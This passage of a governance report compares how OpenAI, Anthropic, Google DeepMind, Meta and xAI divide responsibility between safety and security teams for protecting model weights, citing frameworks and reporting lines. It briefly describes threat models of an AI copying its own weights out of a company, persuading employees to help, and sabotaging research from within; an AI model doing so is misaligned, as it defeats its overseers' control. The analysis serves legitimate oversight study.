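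The government suggested that the board sign off the capability scaling policy, that named individuals be accountable for key decisions, and that companies separate roles within risk management. In the security chapter, it called for board-level responsibility for protective security, which covers buildings and personnel as well as computers. A company that followed both chapters would therefore bring both subjects to its board. The government proposed no common manager below the board. In a passage on keeping developers aware of threats, it observed that AI development and cybersecurity are "2 different skill sets" and that building a team with both would take effort and time.

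The guide was not binding and described itself as a snapshot of ideas that might turn out to be unworkable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, later used the capability-scaling chapter to assess Anthropic's policy. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* calls the policy a "commendable first step" that needs improvement to fulfil several important practices. IAPS also cited an independent analysis by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had ranked Anthropic first among AI companies on capability scaling.

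Both companies answered the UK government under its nine headings. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, first sent as a letter on 5 October, gives capability scaling and security separate pages. The security page, *Security controls including securing model weights*, is a few sentences long and directs readers to a blog post for details. OpenAI reported that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, its technology partner. It also described outside audits, regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and rewards of $200 to $20,000 for people who found security flaws.

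The separate headings are weak evidence of how the companies were organized, because the government had chosen them. OpenAI's descriptions of its teams are better evidence. The company presented Safety Systems, which made its best current models safe to deploy, alongside Superalignment and the new Preparedness team, and discussed investment in security separately. Superalignment was to receive 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023, but the company gave no comparable figure for the staff who protected its model weights.

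### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk in the governance session of a conference on 9 December, Madry (2023) introduced Preparedness as a new team he was still building. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave that team a central role. OpenAI had explained in October that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because model capabilities can grow dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms.

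The framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Preparedness team would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category. A model would rate high for biological weapons, for instance, if it could help someone with basic training in a relevant field to create a known threat.

Every model would get two risk ratings. The pre-mitigation rating assumed the worst known case, including a version specially trained for misuse. The post-mitigation rating took account of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its post-mitigation risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

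Security requirements depended on the pre-mitigation rating. If a model reached a high rating in any category, or OpenAI forecast that it would, OpenAI had to harden its security by the time the model reached that rating. The logic matches Anthropic's, since a thief could remove the safeguards that lowered the post-mitigation rating. OpenAI called this rule "Asset Protection" and defined it as network and computing controls that would help prevent theft, "as assessed and implemented by the Security team". This phrase is the clearest assignment of responsibility for security in either company's policy.

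The framework gave examples of what the rule might require: limiting access to algorithmic secrets or weights to a short list of named people, using a strict approval process, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving security work a higher priority. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not set out a standard list of controls or attackers. The relevant attackers depended on the risk. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a model reached "high" risk for persuasion, and the potential thieves probably included foreign disinformation groups.

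The choice gave the Security team more freedom to respond to the danger, but made it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had done enough. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document and thought it better than he had expected. He objected that it was very vague in several places, that its critical thresholds seemed too high, and that it relied on people honouring its spirit instead of gaming the metrics. OpenAI had labelled the framework a beta and expected to revise it.

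OpenAI recognised that hardening security takes time, so the Preparedness team was to forecast when models would reach dangerous levels. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could propose speeding up security work based on these forecasts. In another worked example, Preparedness finds a better prompting technique and predicts a critical cybersecurity rating within six months. The SAG and chief executive agree, which obliges OpenAI to defend against every newly relevant attacker.

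In one category, autonomy, the rating depended on the quality of security. A model could be rated critical if it could copy its own weights out of the company "under current prevailing security", so a change in the defences could move the same model above or below the threshold. OpenAI's sample tests included whether a model could break through important defences around its weights and whether it could persuade employees to copy them. The Preparedness team would find it hard to run such tests without help from the people who maintained the defences.

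Preparedness was to send a monthly report on risks and possible protective measures to the SAG, company leadership and the board. The SAG would assess the evidence, and its chair would pass the case to leadership with suggested next steps. The chief executive or a designee would then decide, with or without the SAG, and the board could reverse the decision or order a different course, much as in the 2025 framework.

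The Preparedness team could ask for a faster process in an emergency. Leadership was to consult the board when appointing the SAG's members and chair. OpenAI asked the SAG to choose targeted measures and treat a pause in development or deployment as a last resort. The framework mentions neither a CISO nor Matt Knight, who ran OpenAI's security.

Poor security would stop work less directly under OpenAI's policy than under Anthropic's. OpenAI's rules against deployment and further development depended on the post-mitigation rating, while Asset Protection set a deadline without stating what would happen if the Security team missed it. Security could still affect the rating, because OpenAI counted containment among its risk-reducing measures. The SAG and leadership could therefore judge that weak containment made a model too dangerous to develop further, but Anthropic had promised to pause whenever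 a required containment measure was missing.

OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which approved either company's release of models above a certain capability. The board had reviewed GPT-4. It did not focus on earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, so it offered little protection against the theft of weights before release.

### Testing the division between safety and security

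The table applies the three ownership questions to the two policies.

| Question | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security requirement? | Test results trigger the levels fixed in the policy. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No team is named as running the tests. | Preparedness rates the risk, the SAG reviews the rating and the chief executive or a designee decides. The Security team assesses the controls. |
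| Who has the staff and money to meet it? | No team or budget holder named. The ASL-3 list includes funding for substantial capacity and a security red team. | The Security team implements the controls. No budget given. |
| Who can stop work when it is not met? | The company must pause training, but no executive has the stated power to order this. The CISO and chief executive join any decision about deleting weights. | The chief executive or a designee, subject to reversal by the board. Missing security does not trigger an automatic pause. |

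There is fairly good evidence that at OpenAI, safety staff were responsible for the requirement and security staff for the work. A risk rating from Preparedness started the process, and the Security team then had to build the protection. In the persuasion example, the SAG worked with both teams to put the measures in place after leadership had agreed to the rating. OpenAI listed Security among the teams that Preparedness would "call on and coordinate with". However, an OpenAI graphic of its safety teams, reproduced in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, showed Preparedness, Safety Systems and Superalignment, but not Security. The Decoder's caption called these "safety teams" but its article called them "security teams", the same confusion that arises in Spanish.

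The case is weaker for Anthropic. A group that specialised in testing models had inspired the policy, and the kind of tests that safety staff normally run would trigger its security requirements. But Anthropic did not assign the tests or the security work to any department. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw both, and could have come from safety, security or neither.

The simple division is incomplete even at OpenAI, because setting a requirement means deciding both whether a model needs better security and how good that security must be. Preparedness supplied the evidence for the first decision, but the Security team assessed whether the controls were adequate. It was therefore judging its own work, at least until an outside auditor reviewed it. OpenAI did promise independent audits of its risk evaluations and the "corresponding mitigations". At Anthropic, outside security specialists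 supplied much of the detail about how good the protection had to be, through the RAND report.

The companies did not name their authors, and doing so would not have settled the matter. A security engineer can draft a rule that a safety executive then enforces, and an executive can take responsibility for a document that other people wrote. Anthropic's acknowledgements show who gave advice, but not who chose the final wording. Clinton's team plausibly contributed, since the policy's ASL-3 controls overlap with Anthropic's security recommendations from July, but someone else could have copied those recommendations into the policy.

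The policies' omissions are also hard to interpret. Anthropic mentioned its CISO only once, but it might have considered the post's other duties too obvious to list. OpenAI did not name the members of the SAG, which was to bring together expertise from across the company, so Knight could have had a seat. OpenAI's examples of teams that would help with risk ratings included Policy Research, Safety Systems and Superalignment but not Security. The list may not have been complete, though, and the illustrative tests on weights suggest that Security would have had something to contribute.

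Neither policy stated whom the head of security reported to. OpenAI's phrase "call on and coordinate with" does not show this either, because Preparedness was to work the same way with Safety Systems and Superalignment, which OpenAI did count as safety teams.

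## 2024 and 2025: who headed security and to whom they answered

The 2023 policies did not state who managed the heads of security. Board announcements, appointment notices and job advertisements over the next two years provided some of this information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his head of security would report to him. Anthropic's security chief probably answered to the chief technology officer from October 2025. It is unclear who managed security at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

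### A safety researcher's memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was not formally responsible for the company's security. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that OpenAI's defences were far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or important research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

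According to Aschenbrenner, this angered the company's leadership, who gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking information. He said the company made clear that the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

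He and OpenAI disagree about why he lost his job and how good the defences were, but OpenAI did not deny that he had raised the concerns. He was a safety researcher who thought poor security endangered his team's work, and he went first to senior leaders and then to the board. He did not say whether Matt Knight, the head of security, was among those leaders, so it is unclear whether the security team agreed with him or had already asked for more resources.

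### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which brought the heads of safety and security together. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined: Knight, who ran security; three safety leaders, Lilian Weng (Safety Systems), John Schulman (Alignment Science) and Madry (Preparedness); and Pachocki, the chief scientist.

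The membership suggests that OpenAI considered Knight roughly as senior as the three safety heads. It also shows that no single executive below Altman clearly led safety. It does not show who Knight or the safety heads reported to.

At first, the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board. It had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's processes and safeguards and propose improvements, just as the company was starting to train its next frontier model. As a committee member, Altman was reviewing safeguards that he was responsible for as chief executive. The committee could consult outside security experts, including former US cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee in June.

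After the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, that the SSC would become an independent board oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman was no longer a member (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, Fortune).

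Knight and the safety heads were not on the new list either. The committee would instead have "regular engagement with representatives from OpenAI's safety and security teams". This made the SSC more independent of the people it oversaw. The heads of security and safety had served on it together for less than four months.

The new committee had several powers:

- Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations before major releases.
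- It would oversee launches together with the full board, and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.
- It would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release.
- It would approve a new framework combining safety and security, with criteria that a model had to meet before launch.

The SSC could delay releases, but OpenAI did not state whether the committee could also halt training or internal use if the weights were poorly protected. OpenAI gave only "safety concerns" as grounds for delay, though the committee could reasonably have counted weak security as one.

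OpenAI promised to restrict the flow of information between its teams and to hire more people for round-the-clock security operations. It was also considering a centre where AI companies could share information about threats. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had reviewed OpenAI's security and made recommendations covering these measures, but management kept control of the staff and money. OpenAI had also reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely, but it did not mention the security team as part of this reorganisation.

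### Two security chiefs at OpenAI

Later that month, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two research leaders resigned. According to California Insider's *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer, 2 Other Executives Resign*, Altman announced several appointments in a note to staff that he also posted on X. Mark Chen became senior vice president of research, and Knight became CISO. According to The Mainstream, Altman described Knight as "having already served in this capacity for a long time", so the promotion seems to have changed his title more than his work.

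Altman also wrote in the note that six leaders would report to him, including Knight, Chen and Pachocki. This is the clearest public statement of a security head's reporting line at any of the five companies. Knight and Chen therefore had the same manager, who could settle disputes between security and research. Altman did not say who had managed Knight before, so it is unclear whether Murati's departure moved security closer to the chief executive.

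Weng, who ran Safety Systems, was not among the six. Security may therefore have been a level closer to Altman than the main team responsible for making models safe to release. But Altman was describing the leadership after several resignations, and may not have listed everyone who reported to him.

In October, OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from the data analytics company Palantir, where he had been CISO for more than six years. Reports differ on whether he and Knight shared the title:

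- Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) called Stuckey "co-chief information security officer" and reported that he would share the role with Knight.
- SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* gave Stuckey the title and described Knight, with whom he would work, as Head of Security.
- heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reported that Knight would remain Head of Security and that Stuckey would get the title of CISO.

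Later evidence best fits Bloomberg's version. An undated National Cryptologic Foundation biography calls Knight CISO, and Storyboard18 still described him as vice president and CISO when he resigned in January 2026. Both men probably used the title, although Knight may have given it up and later regained it.

How they divided the work is even less clear. Of the three reports, only heise online's stated that Stuckey would be responsible specifically for the security of AI models and systems, which would have made him the main person guarding the weights. Stuckey emphasised compliance, trust and the protection of users, which suggests a broader job. It is also unclear whether he reported to Knight or, like Knight, to Altman.

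Knight's job included work that resembled safety research. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation, he directed research on AI and security that included measuring the risks, and his programme ran grants for people using AI to improve cyber defence. The Preparedness team also assessed models' hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore had people studying AI and cybersecurity in both security and safety, but this does not mean that either side managed the other.

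### The head of Preparedness moves inside Safety Systems

The safety side had less stable leadership. Madry left Preparedness in mid-2024 for a job that Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025) described as focused on AI reasoning, with safety as a related part. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), Weng and another executive, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then oversaw the team's responsibilities. Weng later left OpenAI, and Quiñonero Candela moved to lead recruiting in 2025. Preparedness had no dedicated permanent head when OpenAI advertised the job that December.

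OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, listed the department as Safety Systems and offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. In May 2024, the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems had sat on the SSC as apparent equals. The new head of Preparedness would work within Safety Systems and presumably report to its head, although OpenAI did not name a manager.

The new head would develop threat models, test for dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards. OpenAI described the head's staff as "a small, high-impact team" that would work closely with others across Safety Systems and the company (Business Today, 2025). Promoting the job on X, Altman said he wanted someone to help cybersecurity defenders use advanced models while ensuring that attackers could not use them for harm. The published duties concerned what models can do and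 did not include running OpenAI's own defences.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, finding that a model had reached the High level could require the company to strengthen its security. By the end of that year, the person leading such assessments was to work in Safety Systems, while Knight and Stuckey ran security. If Knight still reported to Altman, Altman was probably the first manager with authority over both Safety Systems and security. Someone in Preparedness who thought the defences inadequate could raise the matter directly with Knight or through the Safety Advisory Group. But if they could not agree, a formal complaint would probably have to go through the head of Safety Systems first.

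OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro for the job two months later, then reorganised the work again in the summer of 2026.

### Anthropic's change of CISO

Jason Clinton remained Anthropic's CISO for most of 2025. In April, Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) described him as the company's top security leader. In September, Vitaly Gudanets joined from Netflix as the new CISO, and Clinton became his deputy. Gudanets had been Netflix's CISO for nearly four years. He had earlier spent more than a decade at Google, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*.

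Neither man's job seems to have been purely commercial or purely about safety. The Stack reported that Gudanets, when he was appointed, said he would strengthen Anthropic's security, protect its research and help ensure that AI development was safe and responsible. Clinton is listed as CISO in his OASIS biography and as deputy CISO in his Databricks biography, but both give the same responsibilities. Perhaps Gudanets took overall charge while Clinton continued to run much of the programme, but it is equally possible that someone changed Clinton's title without rewriting the rest of the biography.

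The best evidence about who managed Gudanets is Anthropic's appointment of Rahul Patil as chief technology officer in October 2025. Anthropic announced that he would oversee engineering "across product, compute, infrastructure, inference, data science, and security". Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reported that Patil answered to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

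Gudanets therefore probably reported to Patil. This is an inference, because Anthropic's announcement about Patil did not mention Gudanets, and Observer's profile of Gudanets did not name his manager. It also assumes that "security" meant the whole security organisation, which is the natural reading. If the word meant only the engineers who build security systems, the CISO could have reported to someone else.

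If so, Anthropic had chosen a conventional arrangement, with the CISO under the head of engineering. Security would then have competed for Patil's attention with the products customers were paying for, and Anthropic had hired him partly to meet growing demand from businesses. It is unclear whether security was part of engineering before October, under the previous chief technology officer, Sam McCandlish. Clinton's manager during his two and a half years as CISO is also unknown.

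According to Observer, Jan Leike, who led alignment science at Anthropic, reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Alignment and security therefore probably had no common manager below the company's most senior executives. A dispute between them might have gone to Daniela Amodei or to her brother Dario, the chief executive. Leike ran only part of the company's safety work, so his reporting line does not show who managed the people who tested models for dangerous capabilities or blocked misuse.

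In spring 2025, Anthropic announced that it would establish an executive risk council, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The company also planned to search its offices for surveillance equipment, divide employees into several clearance levels and reward staff for reporting risks internally. The council's name suggests that it would consider security alongside other dangers, but its membership and powers are not public, so it is unclear whether Clinton or any safety leader had a seat.

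The Information, a technology news site, sells subscribers an organisation chart of 64 influential people at Anthropic, last updated on 12 November 2025. By then, Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees, up from about 300 in December 2023. If 5.2% of them worked in security or related roles, as in May 2025, that was more than 100 people. A team of that size needs several managers, so even confirmation that Gudanets reported to Patil would describe only the top of its reporting structure.

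### Google DeepMind's own team and its parent

John Flynn became Google DeepMind's vice president of security in May 2024. He had been a CISO at Amazon and Uber, and had managed a security operations team at Google between 2005 and 2011. In an interview for SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* about a year after he started, he said he had scientists on his team and felt comfortable with both security and research. He also described work on AI systems that find and automatically fix software vulnerabilities, so his job seems to have included developing AI for security as well as protecting the company.

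DeepMind also had a CISO, Vijay Bolina. An undated biography from the SANS Institute describes him as building a specialised team to deal with emerging risks in "safety, abuse, security and privacy" from future AI systems. It is unclear whether Bolina worked under Flynn, alongside him or before him. A CISO's team may thus take on work that another company would call safety, but the biography does not show that Bolina managed DeepMind's main safety researchers. Anca Dragan led the company's AI safety and alignment work from early 2024.

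Google DeepMind had its own security staff, who coordinated with its parent company, Google. A DeepMind job advertisement, *Strategy & Operations Lead, Global Security*, describes a team responsible for DeepMind's physical and information security operations, including critical incidents. The team also handled governance with Google's teams and outside specialists. Google probably still provided much of the protection for the data centres and software that DeepMind used, but the advertisement does not show who guarded the model weights.

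The most important missing fact is who Flynn reported to. If he reported to DeepMind's chief executive, he and Dragan probably had a common manager within DeepMind. If he reported to a security executive at Google, their first common manager could have been Google's chief executive, who had many other businesses to run. SecurityWeek's interview is consistent with both possibilities.

### One executive for safety and security at Meta

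Meta gave one executive responsibility for security and for much of what it called safety. In June 2022, it appointed Guy Rosen, who had led product safety and integrity, as its first CISO. Rosen said he would continue to oversee both "safety & security risks" (Reuters, *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer*, 2022). According to CIOTechOutlook, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Rosen would have overall accountability for abuse on Meta's platforms and for the security of its products, infrastructure and company information.

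The safety part of Rosen's job at Meta mainly meant protecting people who used services such as Facebook. That differs from testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon, so his job is weak evidence that Meta combined AI safety with security. It does show that a large company could put safety and security functions under the same executive.

Rosen held the post throughout 2024 and 2025. His corporate security organisation probably protected Meta's unreleased AI models, because his responsibility for infrastructure and company information would ordinarily have included them and Meta developed its models in-house rather than through a separate subsidiary like DeepMind. Theft of a finished model mattered less at Meta than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta let the public download the weights of its main Llama models. Meta still had reason to protect models before release, as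 well as its research and users' data.

Meta (2024) said in its annual report that the CISO was part of senior management and regularly updated the board's Audit & Risk Oversight Committee on security incidents and plans for reducing risk. This confirms that Rosen, as CISO, had access to directors, but not who managed him day to day. In a November 2025 reshuffle, he also took charge of bringing AI tools into Meta's internal operations, according to TNW (2026). Ynet's *Meta's top Israeli executive Guy Rosen leaves after 13 years* later described him as leading cybersecurity across the organisation but did not mention specific responsibility for AI models.

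### xAI's unnamed security leader

Elon Musk's xAI hired its own security staff, but the name of its security head is not public. The company's job advertisement *Information Security Engineer* describes a small company with a flat structure, where leadership goes to employees who show initiative and do excellent work. In January 2026, xAI advertised for someone to run the daily work of its security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks and responds to them (*SOC Manager*, 2026).

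The second advertisement suggests that xAI had such a centre or was setting one up by the end of 2025. A flat structure might mean that xAI had no conventional CISO, but both advertisements use the same general description of the company, which xAI could easily have left unchanged after appointing more managers.

### Reporting lines in 2024 and 2025

| Company | Security head | Stated manager | Safety head | Shared forum | Source |
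|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Matt Knight, CISO from September 2024; Dane Stuckey, CISO or co-CISO from October 2024 | Knight: Sam Altman from September 2024. Stuckey: not public | No single head. In May 2024: Lilian Weng (Safety Systems), Aleksander Madry (Preparedness), John Schulman (Alignment Science) | SSC: the heads were members from May to September 2024, after which it heard from their teams | Altman's note to staff; OpenAI; Bloomberg; SecurityWeek |
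| Anthropic | Jason Clinton until September 2025, then Vitaly Gudanets | Not public; for Gudanets, probably Rahul Patil from October 2025 | Jan Leike for alignment science, reporting to Jared Kaplan | Executive risk council planned in 2025; members not public | Anthropic; Observer; NBC Los Angeles |
| Google DeepMind | John Flynn, vice president of security from May 2024; Vijay Bolina, CISO, dates unclear | Not public | Anca Dragan for AI safety and alignment | Not public | SecurityWeek; SANS Institute |
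| Meta | Guy Rosen | Not public | Rosen for abuse on Meta's platforms; for AI models, not public | Not public; the CISO updated the board's Audit & Risk Oversight Committee | Meta; Reuters; CIOTechOutlook |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | xAI |

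## 2024 to June 2026: policies and laws assign responsibility for security

The rules for security teams changed often, as did the teams' leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frontier safety policies, Google DeepMind published its first one, and European and Californian rules began to cover the protection of model weights. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer policies are much clearer about who signs off on security. At both companies, the chief executive does so, advised or joined by someone responsible for managing catastrophic risk, and the head of security has no stated role in the decision.

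### RAND's five security levels

On 30 May 2024, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. Anthropic had drawn on the unpublished report for its 2023 policy. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
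|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | The most capable hacking organisations, mostly state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
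| SL5 | The same organisations, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic later used this finding to justify changing its policy.

The levels measure the strength of a defence, not the danger of a model. A developer still has to decide which of its models need SL2 and which need SL4. That depends on what the models can do, which safety staff are better placed to judge. RAND gave safety and security teams common terms, but did not specify who should choose the level.

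Google DeepMind built RAND's security levels into its policy. Anthropic cited RAND's report as one of several pieces of guidance that it would follow "where appropriate", but kept its own levels, so its ASL-3 is a separate standard from RAND's SL3. OpenAI's two main policy documents do not refer to RAND's levels.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. It described increasingly strict ways of protecting model weights, but did not specify which protection each of its capability thresholds ("critical capability levels") required. A second version, published in February 2025, recommended a RAND security level for each threshold.

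Google DeepMind recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for a model that could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties with weapons such as biological agents. It recommended the same level for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research at a competitive price. A third version, in September 2025, kept this approach and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

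This ordering differs from Anthropic's. At a broadly similar weapons threshold, Anthropic required protection against organised criminals and terrorist groups, which is well above SL2. Google DeepMind kept its strictest security for models that could build better models, presumably because a thief could soon use one to build more powerful systems.

The 2025 framework gave committees the main decision, which was whether to approve the response plan when a model came close enough to a threshold to trigger an alert. The plan would be reviewed by councils such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or the Trust & Safety Compliance Council at its parent company, Google. Their names suggest that they handle safety and compliance. Google DeepMind did not assign a role to John Flynn, its vice president of security, although he may have sat on one of the councils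 or advised it.

Google DeepMind also wrote in the framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. The pairing of thresholds with security levels is therefore as much a recommendation to the industry as a promise about Google's own security.

### Who signs off at Anthropic

Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy on 15 October 2024. In the new policy, "ASL" referred only to safeguards, whereas before it had also referred to models. Each capability threshold had its own required safeguards, so a model could need stricter security without stricter controls on its use. For example, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic would require ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic would also have to argue in writing that it had addressed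 the risk of such a model pursuing its own goals.

The new version added a decision process, which remained through the next two revisions. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company has met the standard. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination". If they decide to go ahead, they must first tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The safeguards must be reapproved at least once a year.

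The Responsible Scaling Officer gained a lot of power. In 2023, the officer mainly oversaw compliance and reported on it. Now the officer approved decisions about training and deployment, and oversaw how the company carried out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". On paper, the officer had a partial role in all three ownership questions: helping to set the requirement, overseeing the resources and being able to withhold approval. But the officer did not manage the security team, and overseeing whether resources were sufficient gave less control than holding the budget.

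Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Neither man had a security title. By late 2025 Kaplan also managed the head of alignment science, so one of the people deciding whether security was good enough was an executive on the research and safety side, probably outside the security team's reporting line.

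Version 2.2 does not mention the CISO, who under the 2023 policy would at least have taken part in a decision about deleting weights. Anthropic promised to ask for comments from "internal teams with visibility into the relevant activities", which surely included security. But these comments were mainly meant to improve the company's future methods, and would inform the decision itself only "in some circumstances".

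Inadequate security could still stop training at Anthropic. If a model needed ASL-3 security that the company could not provide immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures offering the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on a dedicated, isolated network. If that failed, Anthropic would delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would pause the training of any model that was at least as capable. Under this rule, training could resume once the security standard was met, even if controls on misuse, such as classifiers, were unfinished and could still delay a release.

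The security standard became less specific. Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of controls with requirements for a threat model, recognised security frameworks, audit plans and equivalent protection on partners' machines. It moved the detailed controls to a web page of plans, which it called non-binding. The page described decoys, including fake model weights, and a rule that the security team review changes to infrastructure. It also said that the Executive Risk Council was to "oversee security programs" with the backing of senior executives and periodically review whether the programs met the company's obligations.

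SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, called the October 2024 update a step backwards because it replaced precise commitments with more general ones. Anthropic said a standard based on outcomes would let it adapt as it learned more about the risks and possible safeguards. A fixed list of controls can go out of date, but employees and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. Whether the standard of "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" has been met is a judgement for the two people who sign.

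Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found four minor lapses, all in model testing rather than security. For example, one round of testing finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

### The insider rule and the activation of ASL-3

On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March, had committed the company to controls against "most insider risk". The only exception was "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working under the influence of a foreign government.

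Version 2.2 of the policy covers only "basic" insider risk, from people who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. It also excludes anyone a state has compromised.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He pointed out that the policy did not explain which systems "process model weights", and that a large share of employees might have access to such systems. If so, the change removed much of the protection against insiders that ASL-3 had previously required.

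Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not add much to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it expected the danger to come mostly from an AI system sabotaging the company's work from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

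The second reason is stronger than the first. One employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone with suitable hardware could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that this was unlikely, especially since access to the weights required a second person's approval. But its argument depends on how many employees were in the excluded group, and the company did not give a number. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic made the correction after careful thought or because it was convenient.

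The activation of ASL-3 later that month is the best-documented case of a safety test leading to a security programme. It started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under ASL-2 but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After the release, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections around its next, most advanced model even if tests had not shown that it needed them. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need time to fix any problems with them.

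The security work began with a study of how an attacker might reach the weights. Anthropic considered six routes:

- compromising employees' laptops and phones
- tampering with software or services from suppliers
- breaking into offices or coercing staff
- attacking servers in the cloud
- using limited access to gain wider access
- sending stolen data out of the company

An outside partner checked the list, and the company's red teams simulated attacks to find gaps. Outside auditors had earlier suggested important changes to the design of the ASL-3 controls.

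A test of biological knowledge had, in effect, changed the work of people who had nothing to do with weapons or security. Company laptops would now run only approved software. Engineers needed extra reviews for some changes to the code that handled model weights and security, and Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes to limit delays.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 before the programme was finished, while it was still reducing exceptions to its controls. The company could also return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so safety staff could remove an obligation from the security team as well as create one.

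Under the policy, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided that the security standard had been met. The activation report does not name anyone as having signed off or record whether Jason Clinton, then the CISO, agreed.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, dropping the low and medium ratings and keeping two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls while it is still in development and safeguards against misuse before release, so the security obligation comes first, as it does at Anthropic.

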